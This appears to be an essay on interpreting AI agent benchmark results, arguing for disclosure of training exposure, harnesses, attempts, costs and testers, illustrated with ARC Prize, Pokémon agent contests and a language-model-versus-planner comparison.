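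Gao and colleagues list who can see the training tasks, records of attempts, test answers and labels for the skills each task needs in EvoAgentBench. Without that list, the results for a method called Anchor Skill would be misleading. Anchor Skill raised average scores by 7.5, 10.5 and 5.8 points with three models, while the best automatic method for each model raised them by 3.6, 3.5 and 5.7. But Anchor Skill picks its advice using skill labels for the test tasks, and the curators could see the test answers when they produced those labels. The automatic methods don't have these labels. Gao and colleagues describe Anchor Skill as "not a deployable method" and use it only to find out whether good advice would help if an agent could pick it correctly.

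ARC Prize's split between verified and self-reported scores shows who ran the test, but not how an agent prepared. Absence from the verified list isn't a sign of weakness either. To qualify, a commercial API must bring in more than $10 million a month, which ARC Prize treats as a safeguard against companies that tune a model for one benchmark. A small company with an excellent model would not qualify that way.

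The ARC Prize community list also needs careful reading, because its entries come from different tests. It includes a score of 40.3% on public training puzzles from the first edition and a score of 2.0% on semi-private puzzles from the second. The 40.3% is self-reported, while ARC Prize ran the test that produced the 2.0%. Costs range from $3 to $40,000, and some entries have no listed cost.

Fixed hardware sets the computing budget for a contest run but doesn't reveal which agents use hand-written rules. In the ARC Prize milestone contest, the second-placed agent, Reki, had hard-coded rules that favoured clicking on small, rare-coloured shapes. The winning team reported that hand-crafted tools made its model worse. The ranking doesn't show this difference, but the winning entries are open source, so readers can check the code. Reki's builder also made each feature easy to switch off, so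 anyone can measure what the rules contribute.

Zhang and colleagues propose a *Harness Card* with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. The card would fill in much of the "tools" and "attempts and memory" entries. Like Jericho's declared handicaps, it covers only part of the problem. It has no heading for the model's training or the hours the builders spent.

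Official guidance is still at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and asked for comments on a voluntary draft about testing language models. A July document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, does not cover how to interpret results and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

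### Separate tracks or one table

Labels work when a reader can allow for the difference between two rows, but sometimes that isn't possible. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pokémon contest with reinforcement-learning agents, language models, search programs and rule-based bots. The usual battle limit of 60 to 90 seconds per turn was too short for the language models, so the organisers added a version with almost unlimited time. Winning with almost unlimited time is a different achievement from winning at full speed, and labels wouldn't make the two scores comparable, so separate tracks are better here.

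The baseline ratings for reinforcement-learning agents and language models should also go in separate lists. One of these ratings estimates an agent's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, and Karten and colleagues calculated it only within each group when they compared baselines. A 70% rating in one group therefore has no fixed relation to a 70% rating in the other.

The contest's other half, a race to the first gym in *Pokémon Emerald*, is best reported in a single table. The game keeps running while an agent thinks, so slow thinking adds to its finishing time. The winner, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds with 1,608 actions. Deepest came fifth by time but needed only 649 actions, the fewest of any team. A single table with columns for time and actions shows this trade-off, which splitting the entrants up would hide.

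Heatz also would not have fit into a separate track for any one agent family. Its builders had a language model divide the game into subgoals and write a script for each, trained neural networks to imitate the scripts, and then improved the networks with reinforcement learning. The NetHack Challenge had a similar problem because the winner of its neural track relied heavily on hand-written rules.

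It therefore makes more sense to base tracks on conditions organisers can enforce, such as time, hardware, tools and hidden tasks. Organisers can't enforce limits on how much an agent learned or how long its builders worked before the contest, so it is better to report those as labels.

### Reading a table without these entries

Most readers will meet tables that somebody else has already published. The following procedure takes an hour or so for a typical paper.

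1. Write down the claim that people draw from the table, and whether it concerns a model, a system or a method.
2. Find out what the score is measured against.
3. Fill in a privilege table from the paper, its appendices and its code. Write "not reported" where nothing turns up.
4. For each gap, work out which agent it could have helped. If it could only have helped the loser, the ranking is safe from it.
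5. Compare the likely effect of the remaining gaps, and of chance, with the size of the lead.
6. Keep the strongest claim that survives.

The second step can completely change what a score means. PokéLLMon, a language-model agent, won 49% of its battles on a public Pokémon site. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out that the site matches players of similar strength, so anyone who isn't far below human level should win about half the time. The 49% therefore doesn't show that PokéLLMon plays as well as an average player.

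In the third step, it helps to check how much work went into the losing agents. *VGC-Bench* (2025) compares trained Pokémon agents with rule-based bots and a small language model that plays a random move whenever its reply has the wrong format. The researchers acknowledge that the language-model agent "was not thoroughly researched" and that a stronger one is possible, so a win over it is weak evidence about language models in general.

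Published experiments give some idea of how large the effects in the fifth step can be. Changing the harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points, and taking the best of five attempts added 19 points to another agent's score. If a report omits the harness or the number of attempts, an unreported difference in either could be enough to reverse a ten-point lead.

Leaving the harness out of a report can matter even when the models' scores are close, because the harness may change which model ranks higher. On ten of the games in Learn2Play Bench, Li and colleagues measured an average best score of 77.0 for GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5 scored lower in OpenCode (75.8) and higher in Claude Code (83.4). The scores vary by several points between trials, so neither order is certain.

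### Language models against planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares prompted language models with symbolic planners. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as getting packages to the right cities. Any valid plan counts as a solution, and a separate program checks whether each plan is valid.

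In the version of the study with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model solved 245 of 360 tasks, and Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234. The obvious claim is that the best language model now plans better than the best planner. The second step raises no problem, because the score is a plain count of solved tasks. The third step gives this table.

| Entry | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
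|---|---|---|
| Training data and steps | Pretraining unknown | Not reported |
| Pretrained model and version | Preview version, settings listed | None |
| Task-specific code and human hours | A general prompt with two examples from other kinds of task, hours not reported | A general planner, hours not reported |
| Tasks the builders saw | New tasks of publicly known kinds | New tasks of publicly known kinds |
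| Environment access | Full formal description | Full formal description |
| Attempts and memory | One attempt | One search of up to 30 minutes |
| Tools | None | None outside the planner |
| Inference cost | Not reported | Not reported, but one processor core and 8 GiB of memory |
| Test set | 360 tasks, 45 of each of eight kinds | The same |
| Number of runs | One, without error bars | Not reported |
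| Who ran the test | The researchers, two of whom helped build Scorpion Maidu | The same |

The last entry makes the result more believable, since Corrêa and Seipp had no obvious reason to want their own planner to lose.

The computing limits are a more serious problem. The planner had to stop after 30 minutes, while the model could write as much as its provider allowed. Corrêa and colleagues also tested two other planners, DecStar and LAMA. Different planners did best on different kinds of task, and the best planner's scores for each kind add up to 253. Running all three on every task would therefore solve at least 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini, in at most 90 minutes per task on one processor core. Nobody would need to pick a planner in advance, because the checker can test each plan. Gemini might also solve more with extra attempts, so the ranking depends on how much computing each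 side may use.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. Gemini beat the planner Scorpion Maidu 44 to 23 on Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) but lost 16 to 31 on Rovers (coordinating planetary vehicles). Without Childsnack, the planner would lead 211 to 201 overall.

Corrêa and colleagues checked the effect of prior knowledge by replacing every meaningful name with a random string, which doesn't affect the planners. Gemini fell to 231 solved tasks, three fewer than Scorpion Maidu. In its written reasoning, Gemini still identified four of the eight kinds of task from their structure. But it lost a net seven tasks on the kinds it recognised and seven on the others, so recognition alone can't explain how well it did.

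Chance could also account for the original lead. The totals for each kind of task imply that Gemini solved at least 45 tasks that Scorpion Maidu didn't, and that Scorpion Maidu solved at least 34 that Gemini didn't. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 34 would occur about a quarter of the time.

Without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many of these tasks as the best single planner in the test, but this doesn't show that language models now plan better than planners. The comparison also gives strong evidence of progress. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, and no plausible gap in the table could account for that difference. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from training on similar tasks.

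The ranking doesn't show that the planners and the model have different strengths, which may be the most useful conclusion for somebody who needs plans. Together they would solve at least 282 of the 360 tasks. The cheapest approach would be to run the planners first, since they often finish in seconds, and use the model only when they fail.

### Objections to disclosure

Long disclosures often go unread. An eleven-entry table in an appendix won't help someone who sees only a chart on social media, and even a careful footnote didn't stop the press from comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with its predecessor's 7.8%. So a minimum set should appear beside the score itself:

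- the model and harness, with versions;
- practice on the test tasks or similar ones, by the agent or its builders;
- the number of attempts, what carries over, and which attempt counts;
- the inference cost;
- the test set and who ran the test.

For L's 75%, this would take two lines: "model and harness not reported; pretraining unknown, test levels unseen by builders; fifth of five attempts, memory kept; $4 an attempt; 100 held-out levels, tester not reported". The condition most likely to mislead readers if left out should go in the agent's name, as in "GPT-6 Astra (Provider Adapter)", because people who copy a score usually copy the name with it.

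Some entries can't be filled in for closed models. No evaluator can list Gemini's pretraining data, for example. Writing "unknown" is still much better than leaving a blank or entering a zero, because it shows which conclusions to avoid. Unknown pretraining data distorts a comparison less when every row uses the same model. Gao and colleagues argue this about EvoAgentBench, where earlier exposure to the tasks would raise or lower all of a model's scores together. That is probably close to true, although a method that helps a model recall its pretraining data could gain more than the others.

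The third objection is that labels let everyone win something. AstaBench's four levels of openness and three of tooling already make twelve possible categories for 57 agents. In the main results for one of its literature tests, OpenSciLM is the only agent with open code and weights, so it leads that category with 58.0%, while the best agent overall has 87.9%. The category is still useful, because OpenSciLM costs less than half a cent per question and suits someone who can't send data to an outside company. But "best open agent" would be a poor headline when there is only one agent in the category.

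Organisers can limit this by fixing the categories before the results come in, stating what kind of user each category is for, and printing the number of entrants and the overall rank beside every category win. A company could still try ten harnesses and fully disclose only the one in which its model wins. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Organisers could make it much harder by requiring at least one score in a harness they choose.
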